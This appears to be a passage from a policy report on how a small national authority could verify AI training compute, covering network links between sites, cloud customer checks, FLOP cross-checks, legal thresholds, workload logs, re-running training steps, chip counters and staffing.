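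The network question is the most technical. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes how large training clusters are outgrowing single buildings as they run into limits on power and cooling. Equipment makers now sell networks meant to join data centers in different regions, so linked sites will become more common. An official has to be able to read a network diagram and tell a dedicated fiber line from the ordinary internet connection that every data center has.

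The capacity of the line between two sites is a clue to whether a tenant is training one model across both. A typical server with eight H100s has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second for exchanging results with other servers, so 30 servers can send up to 96,000 gigabits per second in total. If the line between the sites carries only 10 gigabits per second, the tenant is unlikely to be training one model across both in the usual way. The sites could still count as linked under the rule if one scheduler balances work between them. The official should ask the operator's network engineer to show where a new job can run, which takes a few minutes and is more informative than the diagram.

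### Objections on cost, privacy and sovereignty

Cloud companies sell to thousands of customers, and a full ownership check on each would cost far more than it was worth. Checking only customers above a size threshold removes most of this burden. One thousand servers can hold at most ten tenants renting 95 or more each at the same time, and at most twenty renting 48 or more. Heim and colleagues make the same point about the largest AI developers, who are few by definition. Finding a large user hidden among many small accounts would cost more, and a small office probably can't afford to look for that routinely. Customers may also move to a country with looser checks, which is a good argument for agreeing on the checks internationally.

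The privacy objection is stronger. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that customer checks in the cloud conflict with privacy law. It also questions whether monitoring what customers do would be legally or commercially viable on the scale required. That seems right for monitoring that involves reading customers' work. But the checks described here need a company's name, its owners and the number of servers it rents, which can be collected without opening customers' files. Some of these records are still personal data, such as shareholders' names and employees' login addresses. A country would need a statute that sets out who may see them, for what purpose and for how long, and a provider would be right to refuse access without one.

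Sovereignty is the hardest of these objections to answer, because the US rule applies American law to contracts between foreign companies outside the United States. A small state that helps enforce it is policing customers another government chose. American companies also dominate the industry, with three of them controlling two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). The same work mentions a 2024 complaint in which the privacy group noyb accused Microsoft of evading its duty to answer requests for data. A small authority may have similar trouble getting answers from such companies.

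A treaty could avoid part of this by applying one threshold to every large tenant, wherever its parent company is based. Heim and colleagues also think that an international scheme will last only if it addresses the concerns of governments outside the United States. In the meantime, a country that keeps its own list of tenants can use it to check a foreign government's claim that a local data center is serving a forbidden customer, and can decide under its own law what to hand over.

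## Assessing declarations about training runs

Meters, import papers and customer files describe machines and companies but don't show what the machines computed. Usually only the developer knows that, so an authority has to start from the developer's declaration. An official can test it with two short calculations of the training compute, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips and how long they ran. If the declaration is complete and honest, the results should roughly agree. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses this kind of cross-check as a way to verify a run, alongside whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters.

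The arithmetic takes a few minutes. The main skill is knowing what to ask for when the two results disagree. They will disagree often, usually for innocent reasons.

### What a useful declaration contains

Suppose the operator of the example facility trained its model before it rented out any servers, so the run had all 8,000 accelerators. It returns this form:

| Item | Declared | Record that could confirm it |
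|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | Size of the saved model files |
| Tokens processed | 10 trillion | Training log |
| Accelerators | 8,000, all at this site | Allocation log, serial list |
| Dates | March 1 to May 29 | Job scheduler, power readings |
| Utilization | Blank | Training log, chip counters |
| Failed or restarted runs | Blank | Job scheduler, saved model files |
| Work after the main training | Blank | Job scheduler |
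| Total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Both calculations |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The form should ask for the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. A developer that goes through a collection of 2.5 trillion tokens four times during training has processed 10 trillion.

The parameter count is easy to check from the size of a checkpoint, a copy of the model that developers save during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Two hundred billion parameters at two bytes each take up 400 gigabytes, and an official can see that size in a directory listing without opening the file. A checkpoint meant for resuming training is several times larger because it also holds the training program's working data.

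The three blank lines in the declaration matter more than they used to. After pretraining, the main training stage, developers refine the model on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on the later stages.

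Those stages can improve a model a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released in December 2026, gives nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.279, for three successive Claude Sonnet models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The three models still scored differently on Anthropic's internal index of capability, at 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A declaration that covered only pretraining would have made them look like the same model.

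The authority also has to choose when developers should declare a training run. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining. Every figure is a forecast at that stage, so the authority should ask for a second declaration, with actual figures, when the run ends.

### Counting from the model

The first calculation needs only the top two lines of the form:

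**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4, for a total of 6. For the declared run, 6 × 200 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the operator's total. This confirms only the operator's arithmetic, since the declared numbers of parameters and tokens could still be wrong.

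In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for some large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If the 200-billion-parameter model used only 25 billion for each token, the correct figure would be 1.5 × 10²⁴, an eighth of the declared one. The form should therefore include both the total number of parameters and the number active per token. An official can use file size to confirm the total, but checking the active number requires the model's configuration file, a short text file that lists the number of experts and how many each token uses.

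The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate text for training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempted answers, and some developers have a model write training data. Generating each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, since the parameters aren't being updated. If the operator's dense model generated 5 trillion tokens during later training, that would add 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

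Whether such work belongs in the total is a legal question, and the Commission's guidelines give the most detailed answer so far:

| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other adjustment of parameters | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the declared model learns to imitate | No |
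| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Exploratory research that only taught the staff something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The exclusion for imitation probably matters most, because a small model can acquire much of a large model's knowledge by training on its answers, and the declared total leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

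### Counting from the chips

The second calculation, which a provider can make from a tenant's bill, estimates total FLOP as accelerators × peak rate × utilization × seconds. An official can use it to estimate how long a declared run should take, or how much computation was possible in a given time. At 40 percent utilization, the example facility performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the declared 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should take about 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days. But the power record shows heavy load for all 90 days between the declared dates. At the same rate, 90 days is enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the declared total.

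The weak point is utilization, which the operator left blank. Forty percent is a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster of this size. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. The Commission assumes 50 percent in one of its worked examples. A less experienced team, a slow network or a sparse model can make utilization much lower.

Operators also differ in whether they include recomputation in their utilization figures. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Full recomputation raises the work from 6 operations per parameter and token to about 8. The Commission doesn't count this extra work toward the total, so a run with full recomputation and 40 percent utilization, including the extra work, would need about 59 days for the same 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

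An H100's peak rate is about twice as high on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the estimate depends on the number format. If the operator trained in the 8-bit format and reached 40 percent of that higher peak, the declared run would take 22 days, and 90 days would be enough for 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. TPP adjusts for bit length, but a FLOP total doesn't, so the declaration has to specify the format.

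When developers split a run across several sites, the model formula gives the compute for the whole run, but the chip formula gives only the local share. If the example run had used another 4,000 accelerators abroad, the local official would see two-thirds of the hardware and could do little to check the rest except ask the other country's authority or the inspectorate. Every declaration should list all the sites and the accelerator-hours at each.

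### Ninety days of load for forty-four days of work

The gap is too large to be explained by rounding. The Commission lets developers estimate their totals to within 30 percent, so a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁵. The recorded power use could have supported a much larger total.

At 20 percent utilization, the site would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and need almost the full 90 days to reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nothing in the power record rules this out, because power draw is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic performed. Electricity use would look much the same if the operator had finished in 44 days and spent the other 46 training a second model of similar size.

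A third account would fit. Recomputation could have stretched the main run to 59 days. Generating the 5 trillion tokens during later training could account for another 29, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. At 10 percent utilization, the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to generate them would take that long. The total is 88 days, which leaves two for restarts. The operator would then have filed an incomplete form, and the correct total would be 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

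An official can use the training log to check whether a run on ten trillion tokens took 90 days or 44. The log is an automatically written file that records the time, the number of tokens processed and the loss at each step. The official can take two lines a day apart, subtract the token counts, and divide by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. The result would be about 1.3 million tokens a second for a 90-day run and 2.6 million for a 44-day run.

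| Explanation | What the records would show | Effect on the declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Slow run | About 1.3 million tokens a second for 90 days | None |
| Recomputation | A setting in the training program, and slower steps | None under the Commission's rules |
| Restarts | Token counts that jump back to an earlier checkpoint | Probably none |
| Later training | Jobs that start from the finished model | Rises |
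| Serving users | Requests from outside the site | None |
| Second model | A separate job with its own checkpoints | Needs its own declaration |

The operator produces all these records, so the official should test them against something the operator doesn't control, such as the utility's record of an outage. If the utility's meter shows that the load collapsed for two hours on April 12, the training log should have a gap for those hours, followed by a restart from a checkpoint. A few such matches, on dates the official picks, make it much more likely that the log is real.

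The authority could reasonably ask first for the training log and the scheduler's list of every job over the 90 days, then for a list of checkpoints with their sizes and dates. The operator can provide all of these without handing over its model or data. It would be odd if the operator couldn't produce a training log for a run that cost tens of millions of dollars, since its own engineers need the log to know whether training is working.

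### The thresholds in law

The declared run would trigger duties in some places and not in others:

| Law | Threshold | Time at the example facility, 40% utilization | What crossing it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP | 9 hours | Helps show that a model is "general-purpose" |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 37 days | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 1 year | Makes its developer a "frontier developer" |
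| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | Defines which models the act covers |

A developer may exceed any of these thresholds if it accepts the duties that follow. In the EU, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers, so a small EU member state wouldn't judge these declarations itself under current law, though it might hold electricity and import records that could be used to check them.

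SB 53's compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release, so an authority enforcing a similar rule would need updated declarations. The National Law Review notes that the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

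At 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example run is only a fifth above the EU threshold, well inside the permitted margin of error. An honest developer could have forecast 0.95 × 10²⁵ and ended up at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Under a treaty, the authority should expect many declarations just below whatever limit negotiators choose. Some developers will have planned their runs to stay under it, which is legal, but the official needs better records for a run near the limit than for one at a tenth of it.

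### When algorithms improve faster than thresholds change

A FLOP threshold is useful only while the size of a training run helps predict the capabilities of the resulting model. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave reasons to doubt that it does, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

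Those estimates had been far off. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as about 100 times below the level of leading models, which would put them near 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one line of Claude models. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of their compute and changed his guess about the number format from 8-bit to 16-bit. He also pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and thinks the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

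Officials should leave outside estimates out of the file. These estimates are based on prices, chip purchases and assumptions about utilization. If skilled people can be wrong by a factor of several about a company that the whole field watches, they will do no better with an unknown developer in a small country. The training log and the accelerator-hours are much better evidence.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. California's law would still cover such a developer if it had ever trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold, but it wouldn't cover a newcomer that never had.

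How fast this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold a year, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses threefold. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and ask how long the example facility would need to train its equal:

| When training starts | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
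|---|---|---|
| Now | 366 days | 366 days |
| In one year | 122 days | 61 days |
| In two years | 41 days | 10 days |

Nobody knows whether either trend will hold, and not every developer will have the best algorithms. Even so, a site that is not a concern under a 10²⁶ threshold today could become a significant one within two years without adding any chips. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN drew the same conclusion about Plan A, which relies on monitoring all the clusters big enough to be dangerous. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, which may still be 10²⁶ or more for the strongest models.

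One response is to lower the threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. The EU's law provides for updates to its threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year. But a lower threshold covers more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues would instead keep adjusting the threshold so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models in the world. Under that rule, a small authority might receive no declarations for years, but it would also have no record of runs just below the threshold.

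Kaplan would add other measures, including tests of the finished model and of how much AI contributes to AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but they require access to the model and people who can test it, and a small authority has neither. Outsiders can check FLOP from chips, hours and logs, and Erben and colleagues, writing before Anthropic's disclosure, judged other measures worse overall for use before a model's release. An earlier work with the same title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends using thresholds to choose which models to examine more closely, and basing the developer's obligations on the results. The disclosure strengthens the case for this approach. It also suggests that a treaty should set its reporting threshold far below any limit, so that the records already exist when negotiators lower the limit.

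### Audited workload logs

A declaration about one run doesn't cover the rest of the site's work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company account for all its computing. The company would keep a database with an entry for every job, listing its accelerator-hours, chip type and time window. The entry for a research job must also include its owner, its code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a job that runs a finished model, the entry lists the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds back into training.

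The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't, and estimates how many chips were idle. It publishes each category's share of computing, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 projects randomly sampled from the work that doesn't make models more capable. In one made-up disclosure, research on capabilities takes 64 percent of computing, serving customers takes 19 percent, and idle chips account for 7 percent. An outside auditor checks the result.

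Dean and Larsen designed this bookkeeping to verify a slowdown across whole companies, but a single site could use it too. Over 90 days, 8,000 accelerators provide 17.28 million accelerator-hours, and the entries plus idle time must add up to that total. At 40 percent utilization, the declared run accounts for about 8.4 million. The operator would have to account for the other 8.9 million as other work or idle time, and the official could then sample those entries the way one samples servers on a list.

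A small authority should probably check only the total compute used. Sorting research by its purpose is hard even for specialists, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition. But an official can confirm the number of accelerators and the hours they ran, which may be difficult for a company's auditor in another country.

The method is not yet reliable enough for a treaty to depend on. Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. That estimate is based on reasoning rather than a trial. At the example facility, 6 percent of the accelerator-hours would equal more than five days of computing by the whole site, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is small compared with the declared run but above the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the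 draft treaty's ban begins.

Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access to internal data. A small authority could reasonably ask a large foreign tenant for the part of such a log that concerns its own country.

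### Re-running part of the declared work

A complete log can still describe training that never happened, and the most direct way to test it is to repeat some of the training. An inspector chooses a checkpoint at random, loads it with the code and data that the operator says came next, trains for a while, and compares the loss at each step with the original log.

Suppose the example run processed 16 million tokens per step for 625,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, giving 625 checkpoints. Repeating ten steps from one checkpoint would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly two hours on eight servers. By the sampling formula used for servers, if a tenth of the checkpoints were false, checking 29 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false checkpoint. Those checks would take about two and a half days on the same eight servers.

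Repeating ten steps tests only the beginning of each stretch between checkpoints. To confirm that one checkpoint leads to the next, the inspector would have to repeat all 1,000 steps, which would occupy the same eight servers for nearly nine days. The results also won't match exactly, because chips round numbers and add them in slightly different orders, so someone has to decide in advance how much difference to accept.

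Storing 625 full checkpoints of about 2.8 terabytes each takes about 1,750 terabytes, and operators normally delete most of them. The authority therefore has to tell the operator before training starts which ones to keep. The operator will also refuse, with good reason, to let its model and data leave the building, so the test has to run on site, on machines that both sides trust.

Rerunning some steps can also settle the utilization question. With the original settings and all 8,000 accelerators, a step should take about 6 seconds if the original run achieved 40 percent utilization and about 12 seconds if it achieved 20 percent. One hundred steps would take between 10 and 21 minutes. A fast result is stronger evidence than a slow one because software can always run below its best speed.

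Re-running confirms that the declared work is real, but to rule out other work on the machines, the authority still needs to check that the accelerator-hours add up. The people working in this field are still mostly researchers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including through recomputation. A small authority could write a duty to keep checkpoints into its rules now and leave the repeat runs to the inspectorate.

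### Counters on the chips

Recent NVIDIA chips already have activity counters, one of which measures the share of time that the matrix arithmetic units, which do nearly all the computation in training, are active. Averaged across 8,000 chips and tracked over 90 days, this measurement would help considerably in distinguishing a slow run from a fast one followed by something else. If activity stayed near 20 percent throughout, the data would support the operator's account. If it was 40 percent for six weeks and then the pattern changed, the official would know which week to ask about.

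An activity counter can overstate useful arithmetic, because recomputation raises the reading without adding to the legal total, and a unit can be active without working at its full rate. An official should therefore compare the reading with the training log rather than simply multiply it by the peak rate.

An operator's staff can collect these readings with the manufacturer's free software, and many operators already do so to find faulty chips. They often delete the detailed readings after a few weeks. A national rule requiring them to keep hourly averages for a year or two would cost operators little and help answer later questions. Eight thousand chips produce about 17 million hourly values in 90 days, which fit easily on a laptop.

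An authority can't yet fully trust the counter readings, because the operator's own software delivers them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has the same problem. A chip that can sign an inspector's random number with a factory key could in principle also sign its counter readings, but an authority can't add that feature to chips already installed. The manufacturer would have to add it, probably at the request of a much larger government. Until then, counter readings are about as reliable as the operator's other logs. They are useful mainly because a false declaration would have to agree with all of the logs and with the electricity meter.

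## Combining the checks and dividing the work among a few staff

The checks have left three open questions at the example facility, and any one check alone would have found at most one of them. Sixty servers appear in the import records but not in the declaration, 46 days of heavy load have no declared work to explain them, and Tenant A has a parent company in a listed country.

### What each check can detect

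| Problem | Power data | Import ledger | Customer files | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty extra servers running on site | Hidden: 0.6 MW is within the error | Visible: 1,060 expected, 1,000 declared | Visible only if someone rents them | Hidden |
| The same sixty switched off in a warehouse | Hidden: they draw nothing | Visible, but not where they are | Hidden | Hidden |
| Sixty smuggled in and running | Hidden | Hidden: no import entry | Visible only if someone rents them | Hidden |
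| Sixty sold and replaced with dummies | Hidden | Hidden: the totals match | Hidden unless a tenant complains | Hidden |
| Forty-six days of unexplained load | Visible, but not what the work was | Hidden: no trace | Partly: whether a tenant had the machines | Visible in a genuine log |
| Tenant A's foreign parent | Hidden | Hidden | Visible in contracts and company registers | Hidden |

Power data is the least sensitive way to count servers. Sixty servers at their full rating draw about 0.6 megawatts, which is less than the 1.7 megawatts of uncertainty from PUE alone. The ledger can be accurate to a single server, but only for servers that someone recorded at the border. Allocation logs are just as precise if the operator kept them honestly. The training calculation can be off by a factor of two when the operator leaves utilization blank, but a genuine log lets an official account for the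 run day by day.

Smuggled servers and dummies may not show up in any of these records, so the authority has to visit the site. If 60 of 1,060 listed servers were dummies, a random sample of 57 from the list would include at least one about 97 percent of the time. If inspectors can reach every room, picking 57 machines at random from the floor gives the same chance of including at least one of 60 unlisted servers.

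If the sixty servers are running in another building, officials are unlikely to find them from outside, so their best chance is to keep tracing them through the paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container, cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioner found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. The sixty servers hold 480 accelerators and would need more cooling, but not an unusual amount for a mid-size building.

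It also matters who produced each record. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares three kinds of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects itself, and other material such as news and tips from other states. A small authority could sort its own files the same way. For the sixty servers, it has customs entries and the manufacturer's serial list, neither of which the operator controls. For Tenant A, it has foreign company registers. For the 46 days, the only outside record is the utility's meter. The authority is most likely to need help checking what the machines computed, because everything it has on that comes from the operator.

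### Which tools are ready

Two works from 2026 rate many of these tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates readiness, where "deployable now" means that working prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" means that the tool still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Avellar and Grunewald rate effectiveness, where "low" means that a cheat with moderate resources could defeat the tool if it were used alone, and "high" means that even a state-backed buyer would struggle to defeat it.

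| Tool | Readiness (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade data and shipping documents | Deployable now | Low |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | High |
| Cloud usage and billing records | Deployable now | Medium |
| Coarse power monitoring | Deployable now | No rating |
| Telling training from other work | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | No rating |
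| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Medium |
| Chip registry | Near-term | No rating |
| Delay-based location checks | Near-term | High |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No rating |
| Proof of training, including repeat runs | Needs research | No rating |

An authority could therefore begin with existing tools, as long as it doesn't need to prove what a hostile operator computed. The ratings are expert judgments, and Avellar and Grunewald say they did not test theirs.

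The high rating for inspections seems too generous. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspection deserves the rating only if inspectors check who is showing them around and have the machines run a workload.

Krawec rates a mandatory hardware inventory as having low feasibility for now because no central body exists to require one, while Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry as highly feasible within a year. The disagreement is mostly about who would require the inventory. A country's parliament can require data centers to file one, so a national authority doesn't have to wait for an international body.

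Using power data to tell training from other work is riskier than its place in the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could disguise training as inference by accepting a 20 percent slowdown. They suggest that an inspector record a machine's power use while reviewing the code it is running, then compare later readings with that baseline. The operator would have to show its code once, which is a lot to ask for a routine check but reasonable after a serious discrepancy.

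### From a discrepancy to a referral

A fixed procedure saves staff time and protects honest operators from improvised accusations. It should start with the cheapest steps:

| Step | Sixty servers | Forty-six days | Tenant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recheck the data | Look for duplicate entries and wrong units | Check the meter's scale and dates | Recalculate TPP, check the date of the register extract |
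| 2. Ask the operator | Serial numbers and locations | Training log and list of all jobs | Contract and customer file |
| 3. Seek a second record | Manufacturer, airline, warehouse | Utility's outage record | Foreign register, tax office |
| 4. Visit | Count crates, test a sample | Inspect checkpoints and chip counters | See where a new job can run |
| 5. Refer to the inspectorate | Ask other countries about the serial numbers | Request a repeat run | Ask what the tenant rents abroad |

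The first step will settle many cases. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of mismatched chemical declarations. For example, some states write "1,500 tonnes" to mean one and a half tonnes, while others use it to mean one thousand five hundred. Misidentifying one chemical can produce two discrepancies, one for each substance. Recording H200 servers as H100s would do the same in a chip ledger.

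For the second step, the authority could borrow from the OPCW's form, where a state picks a cause and enters the quantity it explains. A partial explanation then leaves a visible remainder. If the operator shows that 25 of the 60 servers are abroad for repair and 20 are in storage, the form still shows 15 unexplained. The official should use the form's drop-down menu of causes only to record the operator's answer, not to suggest one.

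A check proposed by Avellar and Grunewald could replace part of a visit for servers that the operator says are in storage. An official names a few serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an approved office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring them back from abroad. They designed the check for US officials, who would otherwise have to fly to the site. An authority an hour's drive away would probably use it only for stored equipment, since pulling working accelerators out of servers is a nuisance for everyone.

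Some discrepancies will remain after all these checks. The OPCW lets a state answer "not identified", which means the state rechecked its records, found no error and stands by its figures. An authority needs a similar category, but it shouldn't close the file while 15 servers are still missing.

Referral should be automatic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron, and they propose that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections without anyone making an accusation. A small authority faces a similar problem at home if the operator is one of the country's largest investors. It could promise in advance to refer any gap of more than ten servers that is still unresolved after 30 days. That would allow two days for rechecking, ten for the operator's answer, ten for outside records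 and about a week for a visit. These limits are suggestions, but 30 days fits within the 90 days between register updates in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

As a last resort, the draft treaty also requires hardware to be powered off if its international body can't get enough assurance about what the hardware is doing. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that it stays off. Months of refusing to explain what all 8,000 accelerators were doing might justify this step, but sixty missing servers wouldn't justify shutting down the other thousand.

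### False alarms and missed violations

An authority can catch more violations by investigating smaller signs, but each false alarm takes time that it could have spent on a real violation. At an innocent site, the five-minute power test for training would raise about three false alarms a day. Investigating them for half an hour each would take 66 working days a year. The running version of the test would raise about one false alarm every three years.

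Requiring two checks to agree also reduces false alarms. Suppose that each of two independent checks catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest months, and that one month in 100 contains a violation:

| Rule for acting | Violations caught | False alarms in 99 honest months |
|---|---|---|
| Either check raises an alarm | 99% | 9.7 |
| One check alone | 90% | 5.0 |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 81% | 0.2 |

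With one check, about 15 percent of alarms would be real. Requiring both checks to agree would raise that to about 77 percent, but the authority would miss nearly twice as many violations. A sensible compromise is to recheck the data after any alarm and reserve visits for cases where two records disagree with the declaration or one large gap remains after the operator has answered. A few visits should still be random, because staff could not detect convincing dummies from records. As with the ledger, the two checks must use records from different parties.

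Investigating every server missing from the ledger would take up much of the analyst's year. But if the authority ignored gaps of fewer than ten, an operator could remove nine servers each quarter, or 36 a year. The authority can catch this by carrying the gap forward instead of starting from zero each quarter. The second nine would then bring the total to 18 and trigger an investigation.

### Five roles and an estimate of the staff

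The tasks require five kinds of knowledge. The workload below is an estimate for a country with the example facility and one smaller site, based on assumed times per task. It includes discrepancies in about 16 of the 22 import consignments, based on the 71 percent rate in the Stimson Center's figures for chemical transfers.

| Role | Estimated working days a year | Total | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
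| Customs and inventory analyst | 12 monthly customs reports × 3, 4 reconciliations × 5, 4 visits × 4, 16 discrepancies × 2 | 104 | Permanent |
| Legal and confidentiality officer | 10 tenant files × 4, 4 register updates × 5, 6 disputes × 5, 40 for the database | 130 | Permanent |
| Cloud or network engineer | 4 log reviews × 6, 4 visits × 3, 14 for queries | 50 | Permanent |
| Power engineer | 12 monthly readings × 1, 4 visits × 3, 6 for queries | 30 | On loan from the energy regulator |
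| Machine-learning specialist | 4 declarations × 5, 2 detailed log checks × 5 | 30 | Part-time, or from the inspectorate |

The total is 344 days. At 200 working days per person, that is 1.7 full-time posts, or 2.4 after adding 40 percent for management, training and revising procedures. If each of the 16 discrepancies took five days instead of two, the total would rise by 48 days.

Three permanent staff would be safer than two, because with only two, nobody would be left in the office during a visit. The three would have 284 days of their own tasks, or about 400 with the same 40 percent added, which leaves around 200 of their 600 days for illness, new sites and occasional serious cases. If all three worked on one case for four weeks, they would use 60 of those days.

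The analyst should be permanent because the ledger depends on what staff remember as well as on written records. Someone has to know why the office accepted an explanation two years ago and notice when the operator offers it again. A customs officer on loan for three years or more could do this job and would bring access to the customs database.

The legal officer reads contracts, traces ownership, sends formal demands and controls who sees the data. The UK's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for controlling access to data. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the authority runs a secure online database for organizations that make declarations and forwards the declarations to the OPCW through an encrypted exchange. In its guidance, the OPCW also tells states to use a code instead of naming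 the other country when they email it about a discrepancy.

This officer could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the most ready to use of their six verification layers, because they need no new technology. They may also be the cheapest way to learn what happened during the 46 days. In a small country, though, an operator may easily guess which of a few dozen technicians talked, so staff should be able to report directly to the inspectorate as well.

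The network engineer has only 50 days of specialist work, but can also do the two training calculations, read the job scheduler and stand in for the analyst. That makes the post worth keeping permanently. The authority would need the machine-learning specialist only when the results disagreed or a developer filed a new declaration. A university researcher on a daily contract could fill this role, provided they have no ties to the operator or its tenants.

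Borrowing the specialist from the inspectorate is cheaper but slightly awkward, because the inspectorate also checks the host state. Relying on the inspectorate makes more sense for work that no small country should duplicate, such as repeat runs, tests of chip signatures, satellite analysis and comparing ledgers across borders. The inspectorate could also bring monitoring equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly retrofit to existing data centers.

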